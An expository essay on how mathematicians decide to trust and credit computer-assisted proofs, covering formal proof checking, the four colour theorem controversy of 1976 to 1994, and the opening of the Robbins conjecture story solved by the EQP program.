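# How mathematicians came to trust and credit computer-found proofs

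## How a proof is normally accepted, and what a computer changes

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement follows from assumptions mathematicians already share. For most of the subject's history, people wrote proofs and other people read them, and mathematicians accepted a theorem once enough competent readers had found no error. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computation far too long for any reader to repeat by hand. Programs have since supplied larger parts of proofs, and by 2026 AI systems were writing complete proofs of some of the best-known open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Each time, mathematicians had to work out whether to believe the result, how to check it and whom to credit. They started from a way of accepting proofs that is looser than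 outsiders tend to assume.

### Informal and formal proofs

Nearly every proof in a journal or textbook is an informal proof, an argument that leaves routine steps to its human readers. One example is an argument for Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. If there were a largest prime, N, we could multiply together all the whole numbers up to N and add one to get a number M. No number from 2 to N divides M, because each leaves a remainder of 1. So M is prime and larger than N, a contradiction. DeDeo and Duede (2026) use this version in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* because it contains a mistake. A number with no divisors from 2 to N need not be prime. If N is 5, then M is 121, which is 11 × 11. The mistake is easy to repair, since M must have a prime factor and that factor must be larger than N. An experienced reader may make this repair almost without noticing.

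A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a program can check every step. People could in principle check it by hand, as Thomas Hales (2026) remarks in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but the number of steps generally rules this out. Much of the extra length comes from things that mathematicians regard as obvious. For example, they treat (A × B) × C and A × (B × C), two ways of building triples from three sets, as the same object. Terence Tao (2024) points out in *Machine assisted proof* that these are different objects in most formal languages, and somebody has to prove that statements about one carry over to the other. DeDeo and Duede count seventeen labelled statements in the informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent theorem in additive combinatorics, and at least 910 definitions and lemmas in the formal version.

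That labour kept formal proofs rare. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston called them "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being in 1993. Tao estimated in 2024 that a formal proof was about twenty times as hard to write as an informal one. By November 2026, Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to formalise their own results.

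Many philosophers and mathematicians hold that an informal proof is correct when someone could, with enough work, expand it into a formal one. DeDeo and Duede think this overlooks a difficulty. The argument about M above was unsound, but nobody could learn that from the fact that programs today accept formal proofs of Euclid's theorem. A formal proof establishes the theorem, but whether it also supports the explanation people have in mind depends on how closely it follows the steps of that explanation, which the checking program does not test.

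### How mathematicians come to believe a proof

Thurston described the usual process from his own experience as a mathematician. Within a subfield, one expert can often explain a significant new proof to another in minutes. Presenting the same proof in a lecture takes an hour, and writing it up takes fifteen or twenty pages, which a specialist needs hours or days to read. Newcomers learn from seminars and colleagues which theorems they may quote, often without reading the proofs. As a graduate student, Thurston distrusted this practice, but he found that people could produce the arguments when asked. He also found published theorems that people in the field generally knew to be false. Mathematicians mostly carried their knowledge in their heads, and the papers supported it.

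Journals add refereeing, in which expert readers chosen by the journal check a submitted paper. An editor of several journals acknowledges in *Accepted proofs* (2023) that prejudice can enter in any number of ways and that esoteric fields have few experts to ask. Journals also want referees to judge whether a paper is interesting, which Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, distinguishes from whether it is correct. Referees check papers line by line less often than the public might suppose. According to Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, papers in some fields routinely run past a hundred pages, and referees do not always check them in detail unless the result is very prominent. Readers rely instead on what Klowden and Tao call "smell", an experienced mathematician's impression of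 how convincing an argument is before checking its steps.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates these habits. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in lectures in Cambridge in June 1993. Thurston wrote that autumn that the experts had quickly come to believe it because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Then Nick Katz, one of the referees, found a gap in the manuscript. Richard Brent's *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts that by September 1994 Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor were almost ready to admit defeat, when Wiles saw how an approach he had abandoned three years earlier could close the gap.

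Most papers get far less scrutiny than that, and an error can go unnoticed for years. Vladimir Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, described two such errors in his own work. One was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became a foundation for part of algebraic geometry. From 1993, several groups studied the paper in seminars and built on it, but nobody noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong until 1999–2000, when Voevodsky lectured on the material and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be proved as stated, though a weaker one turned out to be enough for all the applications. Voevodsky's explanation was that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

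In Voevodsky's other story, Carlos Simpson circulated a counterexample in 1998 to a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published about nine years before. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it remained unclear whether he or they had made the mistake, and Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013. Other researchers quietly stopped using it, but none challenged Voevodsky or Kapranov. Voevodsky's later warning in *Publications*, on his website, still places the error only "probably" in a particular lemma.

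Publication therefore does not settle whether mathematicians accept a proof. Grigori Perelman never published his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in a journal, and mathematicians accept it. Shinichi Mochizuki published his claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a, b and a + b, in a journal while he was its editor-in-chief. Brent reports that the community has not generally accepted it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that there was no proof; Mochizuki maintains that there is one. Such unresolved disputes are unusual. When Edward Nelson announced in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, other mathematicians pointed to a subtle flaw and Nelson withdrew the claim. According to Klowden and Tao, mathematicians can reach agreement in this way because anyone may, in principle, demand that an author spell out a doubtful step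 all the way down to the axioms.

### Truth, understanding and credit

A proof of this ordinary kind established that its result was true. Someone also had to think it through to write it, so at least one person understood why the result held, and others could learn it from them. Mathematicians also knew from the author's name whom to credit, including with priority, which is recognition as the first to obtain a result. As long as the same human effort produced truth, understanding and credit, there was little reason to treat them separately.

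Even without computers, a theorem could be true and clearly credited while few people understood it. Early in his career Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years other people were leaving the field, though he thought plenty of good problems remained. He believed they left because his papers recorded conclusions without the background others needed to understand them, and because colleagues who wanted what he called "theorem-credits" saw little left for themselves.

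Truth, understanding and credit also supported one another, which matters more for what came later. Voevodsky's colleagues treated his reputation, built on credit for past work, as evidence that his lemmas were true. Understanding served as evidence too. Klowden and Tao observe that one wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but if the argument has a clear strategy, a reader has grounds to expect that someone can repair it. A proof that no person thought of, or that no one can follow, has neither kind of support, so mathematicians need other grounds for believing it.

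### Finding and checking

Some answers can be checked without trusting their source. One example is a pair of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The obvious way to find them is to try dividing by each prime in turn, but the first 22 primes fail before 83 succeeds. A cleverer person might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Either way, anyone who receives the answer can check it in a few seconds by multiplying 83 by 97. The check is just as convincing if the answer came from a guess, a faulty program or a known liar.

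The pair 83 and 97 is a small example of a certificate, a record produced by a search program that lets a simpler program confirm the result without repeating the search. Some searches don't produce such a convenient certificate. For example, someone who shows by trial division that 8053 is prime has only 24 failed divisions to report. A sceptic who is told only that every division failed must either trust the claim or repeat the work. (Shorter certificates for primes exist, but they take some number theory.) Mathematicians often ask computers to show that something doesn't exist, such as a counterexample or an arrangement that works. To make such an answer checkable, the program has to record why each possibility failed, and that record can be enormous.

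### What each use of a computer asks people to trust

Computers have played four roles in the proofs of well-known theorems, and each requires readers to trust something different. The oldest is checking many cases in a human argument. A mathematician proves that a theorem holds in general if it holds in each case on a finite list, and a program checks the cases, as in the four colour theorem. Readers must trust both the human argument that the list is complete and the computation. Tao names several ways the computation can go wrong: rounding errors, bugs, bad input data, a faulty compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions), or a correct calculation of something other than what the argument needed. Such a proof is no longer surveyable, because a person cannot read through it and check it as a whole.

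By the 1990s programs were also searching for proofs by themselves. A person states the problem in a precise language, and the program looks for a solution or a derivation. One widely used program of this kind is the SAT solver, which decides whether true/false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is satisfied. For example, it reports that no setting satisfies the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y". The third clause requires y to be false, the first then requires x to be true, and the second fails. Mathematicians can translate many finite problems into such lists, with thousands of variables. They have to trust the translation, and they also have to trust the solver, usually a complicated and heavily tuned program, unless it produces a certificate.

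A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The idea goes back to Automath in 1968. By 1997 people had used a proof assistant to check a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, but when Voevodsky looked for a practical one around 2000, he found none. The main ones today are Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is now the most popular among mathematicians. Taylor's main reason for using Lean is Mathlib, its large shared library of checked definitions and theorems. A new proof can build on Mathlib much as a paper builds on the literature, except that Lean has checked every proof in Mathlib.

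Correctness in such a system depends on the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step. The rest of the program may search, guess and contain bugs, because the kernel still checks whatever it produces. The kernel's size matters because a sceptic may want to read it. Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) repeats a remark by J Moore about an early prover, NQTHM, that for a long time anyone who wanted to believe its results would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, because the program was longer. With a small kernel, a sceptic can read the checker instead of the proof, or write another checker and run the same proof through it. Pollack was replying to Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that people could only accept machine-checked proofs on faith or reject them, since such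 proofs could not gain credibility gradually. He thought they could, through repeated independent checking. He conceded that this still requires some trust in physical machines, which a proof on paper does not.

Pollack also separated two easily confused questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first, but the second requires a statement check, in which a person confirms that the theorem written in the formal language is the one people meant. Klowden and Tao give Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Some conventions start the natural numbers at 0, and if the formal statement lets a, b and c be zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample and a program will correctly certify that the "theorem" is false. The person doing the check doesn't need to read the proof, only the final statement, the definitions it rests on and any assumptions the proof makes along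 the way.

Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, took up the last of the four roles when they began to write proofs themselves. If a model writes an informal proof, readers must again rely on refereeing, and referees have less evidence to judge by. Klowden and Tao argue that smell is a poor guide because the models' training favours text that looks like a correct proof. Their examples of crude blunders, from March 2026, were soon out of date. By October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were calling AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. The number of papers is another difficulty. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that month, and around 45% of them came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code,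 according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

If the model writes a formal proof, nobody has to trust the model about the steps, since the kernel checks them. People still have to trust the kernel and check that the model proved the right statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, much of the work of checking the statement was already done when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in November 2026. Mathlib contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched this statement exactly to the theorem Alpöge's code proved.

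## The four colour theorem and the argument over unread proofs, 1976 to 1994

The four colour theorem states that any map on a flat surface can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours, provided each country is in one piece. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, after noticing that he needed only four colours for the counties of England. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof relied on about 1,200 hours of computing and on hundreds of pages of cases that they and their families had checked by hand. The argument that followed was mostly about the computing, although most of the mistakes people found were in the pages checked by hand.

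### Removing a country from the smallest counterexample

Suppose the theorem is false. Then some maps need more than four colours, and among them we can pick one with the fewest countries. Four colours are enough for every smaller map. From the first serious attempt in 1879 to the proof of 1976, mathematicians tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist by removing part of it, colouring the smaller map that remained, and extending that colouring to the whole map.

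*On the Four Color Problem* (Cohen and Miller, 1987) treats the easiest case, a country T with three neighbours A, B and C, as follows. We erase the border between T and A to merge them into one country. The new map has one country fewer than the smallest counterexample, so it can be coloured with four colours. We then restore the border, let A keep the colour of the merged country, and leave T blank. No two neighbouring countries clash, because restoring the border changed nothing for any country except T. The three neighbours use at most three colours, so at least one of the four is left for T. This gives a four-colouring of a map that was supposed to need a fifth colour, so the smallest counterexample has no country with three neighbours.

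Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published a proof of the whole theorem in 1879. He needed a new idea for a country with four neighbours, because the neighbours might use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. Kempe started at the red neighbour and collected every country reachable from it through red and green countries alone. This collection is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour, because any red or green country that borders a country in the chain is also in the chain.

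If the green neighbour is not in the chain, the swap turns the red neighbour green, and red becomes free for the country in the middle. If the green neighbour is in the chain, the chain and the middle country form a closed ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. A chain of blue and yellow countries starting from the blue neighbour cannot cross that ring. Swapping its colours turns the blue neighbour yellow and leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, so blue becomes free.

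Kempe tried to treat five neighbours in the same way. Two of them must share a colour, so suppose the order is red, blue, green, yellow, blue. A single swap works unless one chain joins the red neighbour to the green one and another joins the red neighbour to the yellow one. In that case Kempe made two swaps. The red–green chain separates one blue neighbour from the yellow neighbour, so a blue–yellow swap can turn that blue neighbour yellow. The red–yellow chain separates the other blue neighbour from the green neighbour, so a blue–green swap can turn it green. No neighbour is then blue, so blue is free for the middle.

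Either swap is valid by itself, but Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that the two can interfere. ETSU's lecture notes *The Four-Colour Theorem* explain that this can happen when the red–green and red–yellow chains cross. The blue–yellow swap may then turn a yellow country blue while the blue–green swap turns a neighbouring green country blue. Heawood kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

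Kempe's paper was short, and anyone in the field could read it from beginning to end. The referee, William Story, noticed some gaps and published a note intended to repair them, but nobody noticed the fatal one for eleven years.

### Unavoidable sets and discharging

Heawood's discovery left Kempe's plan intact. A configuration is a cluster of adjoining countries, described by how many sides each one has and how they fit together. It is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, as is the case for a country with three neighbours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in it.

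Mathematicians find unavoidable sets by counting sides. Arthur Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every junction. Let such a map have F countries, E borders and V junctions. Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2. Three borders meet at each junction and each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E, and substituting this gives 6F − 2E = 12. Each border is a side of two countries, so 2E is the total number of sides. Therefore, if we give every country with k sides a score of 6 − k, the scores add up to 12. Only countries with fewer than six sides have positive scores, so every such map contains at least one country with fewer than six sides.

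Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of countries with two, three, four or five sides, and his proof failed only for the pentagon. Later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger clusters of countries. Paul Wernicke proved in 1904 that a map with no country of fewer than five sides must contain either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Wilson (2016) proves this in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* by discharging, a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented and published in 1969.

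We can treat the scores as electric charges, so a pentagon has charge 1, a hexagon 0, a heptagon −1 and so on. Suppose a map contains neither of Wernicke's pairs. Then all five neighbours of every pentagon have at least seven sides. Now each pentagon gives a fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour. Every pentagon drops to 0 and every hexagon stays at 0. A heptagon would need at least six pentagons among its seven neighbours to rise above 0, but then two of those pentagons would be adjacent, contrary to our assumption. Larger countries start with even lower charges and stay negative for the same reason. So no country has a positive charge. But moving charge does not change the total, which is still 12. This is a contradiction, so the map must contain one of the pairs.

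Nobody could show that Wernicke's pairs were reducible. Larger configurations were more likely to be reducible, but an unavoidable set needs many more of them, and more elaborate rules for moving charge. By the late 1940s Heesch was saying in lectures that he believed an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed. Haken, then a student in Kiel, heard him speak and later remembered Heesch mentioning about ten thousand cases, of which he had checked five hundred at roughly one a day.

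### What the computer tested

George Birkhoff had shown in 1913 that a cluster of four pentagons, now called the Birkhoff diamond, is reducible. A ring of six countries surrounds it. If we remove the diamond from a smallest counterexample, the rest of the map has a four-colouring, but we don't know which colours the ring receives. The ring can be coloured in 31 ways, not counting renamings of the colours. Sixteen of these extend directly to the four pentagons. For each of the other 15, one has to show that swapping colours in the rest of the map leads to a colouring that does extend.

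In *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas works through one of these. He numbers the colours 1 to 4 and supposes that the ring countries have colours 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in order. He then follows the chain of colours 1 and 4 that starts at the first ring country.

- If the chain does not reach the third ring country, swap 1 and 4 along it. The ring becomes 4, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, or 4, 2, 1, 3, 4, 2 if the chain reaches the fifth country. Both extend to the diamond.
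- If the chain does reach the third country, it cuts the second country off from the fourth and the sixth. Swapping 2 and 3 on the chain from the second country gives 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, which also extends.

The argument covers every way the rest of the map could look, which is how a finite check can deal with infinitely many maps.

A program can run this kind of test on any configuration. It lists the ring colourings that extend inwards, then repeatedly adds any other colouring that swaps can always turn into one already on the list. If every ring colouring ends up on the list, the configuration is reducible. If not, the program can try replacing the configuration with something smaller instead of removing it, which leaves fewer ring colourings to consider. In 1965, Karl Dürre, a schoolteacher working with Heesch, used a program to confirm Birkhoff's result.

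The difficulty was the size of the rings. A ring of six countries has 31 colourings, but a ring of 14 has 199,291, and each extra country multiplied the computer time by about four. Early estimates suggested that the proof might need rings of 18 countries. Appel and Haken reckoned that a thousand configurations of that size would have taken a fast computer about eleven years.

An episode in 1971 showed that these computations needed checking too. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proved that the whole theorem would follow if a particular configuration with a ring of 14 were reducible. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had already passed the test for reducibility. Shimamoto asked for the test to be run again anyway. Word of a proof was already spreading when, after 26 hours, the new run showed that the configuration was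 not reducible by this method.

Haken and Appel, who joined forces in 1972, concentrated on finding an unavoidable set, while their rivals collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Heesch had noticed features that seemed to stop a configuration from being reducible, so Haken and Appel looked for a set that avoided these features and left the reducibility tests until later. At first they used a program to do the discharging, and they revised it every couple of weeks. In late 1975 they found that they needed to let charge jump over hexagons. This would have meant rewriting the program from scratch, so they did the final discharging by hand.

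This decision determined what readers would later have to trust. The final procedure had 487 discharging rules, and people checked by hand about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries with positive charge. The computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using programs that Appel developed with a graduate student, John Koch. If a test took more than 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 on a faster one, they dropped the configuration and replaced it with others. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40-hour weeks would take about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

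### Checking and publishing the proof

Haken, Appel and Haken's daughter Dorothea spent months on the hand-checked part. One of them wrote each section and the other two read it. By late June 1976 they had a complete set, and Appel wrote on the department's blackboard that "modulo careful checking" four colours appeared to suffice. He was due to leave for France in late July, and they knew others were close to a proof, so they enlisted their children to help check the work. Laurel Appel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical. She corrected all but about 50 herself, and the rest took five days.

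Haken took this as a sign of the proof's "incredible stability". If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could usually replace it with others quickly. In *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton (2009) remembers Haken, a former Siemens engineer, explaining this before a talk at Yale. Lipton thought Haken had "over-engineered" the proof, as one would a bridge. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but an easy repair helps only if somebody notices the fault. Some other computer proofs can't be repaired this way. When Clement Lam's team ruled out a geometrical arrangement called a projective plane of order 10 in 1989, one overlooked solution would have made the result false.

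Appel and Haken sent complete preprints of their proof to everyone in the field on 22 July 1976. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist who had publicly doubted that the method could work, responded with a verse comparing the proof to the killing of the Kraken, a sea monster. Appel and Haken submitted the paper to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, partly so that they could suggest referees. Frank Allaire in Canada, a rival who had better reducibility methods and had expected to finish his own proof within months, refereed the reducibility part. Jean Mayer in France refereed the discharging part, and Appel spent much of his sabbatical in Montpellier going through it with him step by step. This was closer refereeing than most papers get, but Mayer's review was less independent because Appel was there to answer his questions.

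The paper appeared in two parts in 1977, one on discharging and one, co-written with Koch, on reducibility. A supplement came on microfiche, sheets of film that hold shrunken pages and need a special viewer. Wilson counts 450 pages in the supplement. In 1986 Appel and Haken described 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 microfiche pages with still more diagrams and thousands of individual checks of claims made in the paper's 24 lemmas. They acknowledged that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail".

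Accounts of the proof disagree about how many configurations it used, partly because Appel and Haken kept reducing the number. According to Wilson, the preprint of July 1976 had 1,936. They then removed repeats and any configuration that contained another, which left 1,482 in the printed paper. They later reduced the set to 1,405. Thomas gives 1,476, without saying at what stage, and other accounts give 1,834, usually as the size before the cut to 1,482. Appel saw no point in seeking the smallest possible set. He remarked that replacing twelve configurations with one is no improvement if the twelve take five minutes to test and the one takes two hours.

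### Schmidt's error and the replies of 1986 and 1989

Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student in Aachen, made the most thorough attempt that Thomas knew of to verify the published proof. He checked about 40 per cent of the part on discharging in the year he had for his master's thesis. *Überprüfung des beweises für den Vierfarbensatz* ("Checking the proof of the four colour theorem"; Schmidt 1982) includes a discharging program and its output in an appendix, so a computer helped check what people had done by hand. Schmidt found a mistake in the discharging that took Haken two weeks to correct. Wilson reports that, apart from this, a drawing error in one configuration and a few misprints, nobody has found a significant error in the proof.

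News of the mistake grew into rumours that the proof had collapsed. In 1987 Cohen and Miller called these rumours unfounded, along with others that somebody had independently checked the whole proof. The editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to give an accurate account, and they accepted in 1986, "although it is a pity to spike a good rumor". Their article, *The four color proof suffices*, explained the error and how their methods allowed them to repair it. In 1989 they published *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, a book of more than 700 pages that corrected all the known errors and included a printed version of the microfiche.

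The book made the proof easier to inspect, but Thomas wrote in 1998 that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand.

### Did mathematicians doubt the theorem or dislike the proof?

Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, had expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Ted Swart, another researcher on the problem, remembered it as slightly more than polite. One mathematician after another expressed unease about the computer's role. Many suggested that there might be an error in the hundreds of pages of printout, and Albers wondered whether they were hoping for one. They also hoped for a much shorter proof.

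Some of the early doubt had little to do with computers and came from the failure of earlier proofs, including Kempe's and another from 1880. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, the *New York Times* at first declined to report the result because proofs of the theorem "were all false anyway". People who doubted the proof for this reason could change their minds as the years passed and no fatal error appeared.

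Others accepted the result but resented the way Appel and Haken had obtained it. The head of one mathematics department refused to let them meet his graduate students. He argued that they had settled the problem by "totally inappropriate means", and that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a satisfactory proof, because there was no credit in being second. Thurston noticed something similar in his own field, which people left because they saw little credit remaining for them.

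The writer and mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem was true. It showed that a suitable set of configurations existed, but to him this looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Appel did not defend the proof's beauty, and when people told him that mathematics should be clean and elegant, he agreed.

Many of the recollections in Wilson's history come from interviews by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who spoke to Appel, Haken, Swart and others and published his own history of the proof, *Slaying the Kraken*, in 1999. These first-hand accounts are valuable, but most come from people who had worked on the problem, so they may make the critics look more hostile to computers than they were. In *Math Pioneers*, Brooks reports Appel recalling that most mathematicians in the 1970s had no interest in computers and treated colleagues who enjoyed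 them as "doing something non-mathematical or suspect".

Cohen and Miller were among the critics and made both complaints. They wrote that the community regarded the problem as dead even though "nobody knows whether four colors are sufficient to color all planar maps". They also wrote that even a correct version would be inadequate, because a decent proof should at least explain why its result is true. The four colour proof consisted of a separate contradiction for each item on a long list.

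The most specific doubts came from specialists who tried to read the proof. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues said that mathematicians had not fully accepted it because nobody could check the computer part by hand and nobody had checked all of the hand part. Wilson reports that the hand part worried them more. They spent a week on the details, gave up and decided to find their own proof, which they published in 1997. They doubted the proof but evidently expected the theorem to be true, since they used the same general method themselves.

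### Does an unread proof make mathematics empirical?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought the proof had changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), he argued that a proof has to be surveyable, and that nobody had surveyed the reducibility part of this one. He said mathematicians believed it because they trusted a computer's output, as a physicist trusts an instrument, and that this trust rested on facts about how machines and programs behave. In *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*, Rutherford (2026) summarises his view as treating the computer's verification as an empirical observation, not a logical argument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem as proved had to accept that mathematical knowledge could be partly empirical.

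Critics of the proof had made a similar point more bluntly, objecting that it amounted to "the computer says", according to an account in Celebratio Mathematica, an online archive on mathematicians and their work. Some people asked how this differed from believing a theorem because John von Neumann, a mathematician renowned for his ability, had said it was true.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He argued that surveying a proof is one way to check it and running a program is another, so the computer had given mathematicians a new way of checking without changing the concept of proof. This is a good answer to the claim that the meaning of "proof" had changed, but Tymoczko could accept it and still say that knowledge of the four colour theorem depends on evidence about machines.

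Also in 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that such dependence was nothing new. Anyone who relies on a long calculation assumes that the method is sound, that whoever carried it out followed the method correctly, and that the reported answer is the one they got. At least some of these assumptions are empirical, even when a person does the calculation by hand. If the four colour theorem is partly empirical for this reason, so is a good deal of older mathematics.

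The history of the problem supports Detlefsen and Luker, since mathematicians could survey Kempe's argument and still accepted it, though it was wrong. Rutherford notes a related reply to Tymoczko, that the hand-checked parts of Appel and Haken's work contained more errors than the machine-checked parts, but this comparison is weaker than it seems because people could read the hand-checked pages and find the mistakes, while a fault in the computing might have been harder to notice. Repeating the work is better evidence. Thomas points out that many researchers had written programs to test reducibility, so they could compare intermediate numbers. He thought it far less likely that the same computer error would occur on different machines and compilers than that people would slip while checking as many cases, but he conceded that a program is much harder to check than a written proof of the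 same length.

Tyler Burge questioned the word "empirical" in 1998. Readers need working eyes and a reliable memory to follow the case for a theorem, but facts about eyes and memory are not part of that case. Burge argued that people can be entitled to rely on a computer in a similar way, much as they rely on other people's word, as long as they have no reason for doubt. Knowledge gained this way could still be a priori, meaning its justification does not depend on observation.

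Burge and Tymoczko disagree over whether the machine's reliability is a premise in the argument or only a condition for obtaining it. Burge's view fits the ordinary use of a calculator well, but it is less helpful for a disputed proof, where people have reasons for doubt and want evidence that the program works. Shimamoto was in this position in 1971, when rerunning the test exposed the false entry on Heesch's list.

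According to Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Haken answered the demand for something readable at a congress in Helsinki in 1978. He distinguished the proof, a finite sequence of elementary logical steps, from the demonstration that people read. He said the computer could print the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

### Social processes and understanding

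In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis opposed a movement to prove programs correct with long formal proofs, but their argument also applies to Haken's 30,000 pages. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of discussing it, teaching it, simplifying it and using it in other work. Nobody would do this with long, tedious program verifications, they argued, so such proofs could never earn the same confidence.

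Parts of the four colour proof did go through such a process. Haken lectured on it across the United States, and Appel in France and England. Discharging became a standard tool in graph theory. Schmidt's error came to light because someone checked. But this attention went mainly to the strategy and the discharging. The thousands of reducibility tests gave mathematicians nothing to discuss or teach, and confidence in them came from running programs again. Rerunning programs is closer to the repeated checking that Pollack later defended than to the process the three authors had in mind.

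Lipton returned to the question in 2009. He wrote that the best way to be sure of a proof is to see people use it, generalise it and reprove the result in other ways. He tended to think that Appel and Haken's proof was correct, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, who had described helping with the programming, and he admired Haken for saying that earlier researchers had done four-fifths of the work. He wrote that "someone like that deserves to be right". He meant the remark affectionately, not as an argument, but it is a fair example of how people form opinions about proofs they haven't read.

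The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted to remove the need for such judgements. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* that he drafted in response to Appel and Haken's article, McCarthy (1986) argued that making the proof more elegant, intelligible and convincing required more use of the computer. He proposed a single run of a program, together with a machine-checked proof that the program would output "yes" only if the theorem was true. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005 met much the same need with a proof assistant.

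In his 1994 essay, Thurston interpreted the controversy as a sign that people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true. He thought it had never really been about correctness. He replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He compared the controversy to the experience of a newcomer to computers who prints a table of the first 10,000 primes and then finds that they didn't want a list of answers.

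This interpretation fits Stewart's complaint. It also fits the department head's objection, though not so well his wish to protect his students. At a Royal Society meeting that Lipton attended in 2004, Michael Atiyah, Paul Cohen, Jean-Pierre Serre and other eminent mathematicians likewise argued against computer-aided proofs, mainly because they thought a proof should give insight. But Thurston underrated the doubts about correctness. Cohen and Miller had said outright that nobody knew whether the theorem was true, and Robertson and colleagues thought the unchecked discharging was a serious enough problem to justify a year's work on a new proof.

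Those doubts were much easier to address than the wish for an explanation. Robertson and colleagues used a computer for both the discharging and the reducibility tests, and others confirmed each part with their own programs. The new proof was shorter and easier to verify but still worked through a long list of configurations. Thomas, one of its four authors, wrote of the theorem in 1998 that "even today it is not yet fully understood".

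## The Robbins conjecture and the first credit given to programs, 1996

On 10 October 1996 a program called EQP, short for "equational prover", found a proof that mathematicians had sought since the 1930s. The search took about eight days, but the US Department of Energy, which supported the work, counted only 15 steps in the proof. People could therefore check it by hand, unlike the computer's part of the 1976 four colour proof. William McCune, who wrote EQP at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, had not known the solution himself, so it was less obvious whom to credit than it had been in 1976.

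### Robbins's equation

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". We can write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". "And" then needs no symbol, because "x and y" means the same as n(n(x) + n(y)). In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that every law of Boolean algebra follows from three equations, which McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, writes as follows:

- x + y = y + x
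- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Soon afterwards Huntington's student Herbert Robbins conjectured that an equation with one fewer n could replace the third:

- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

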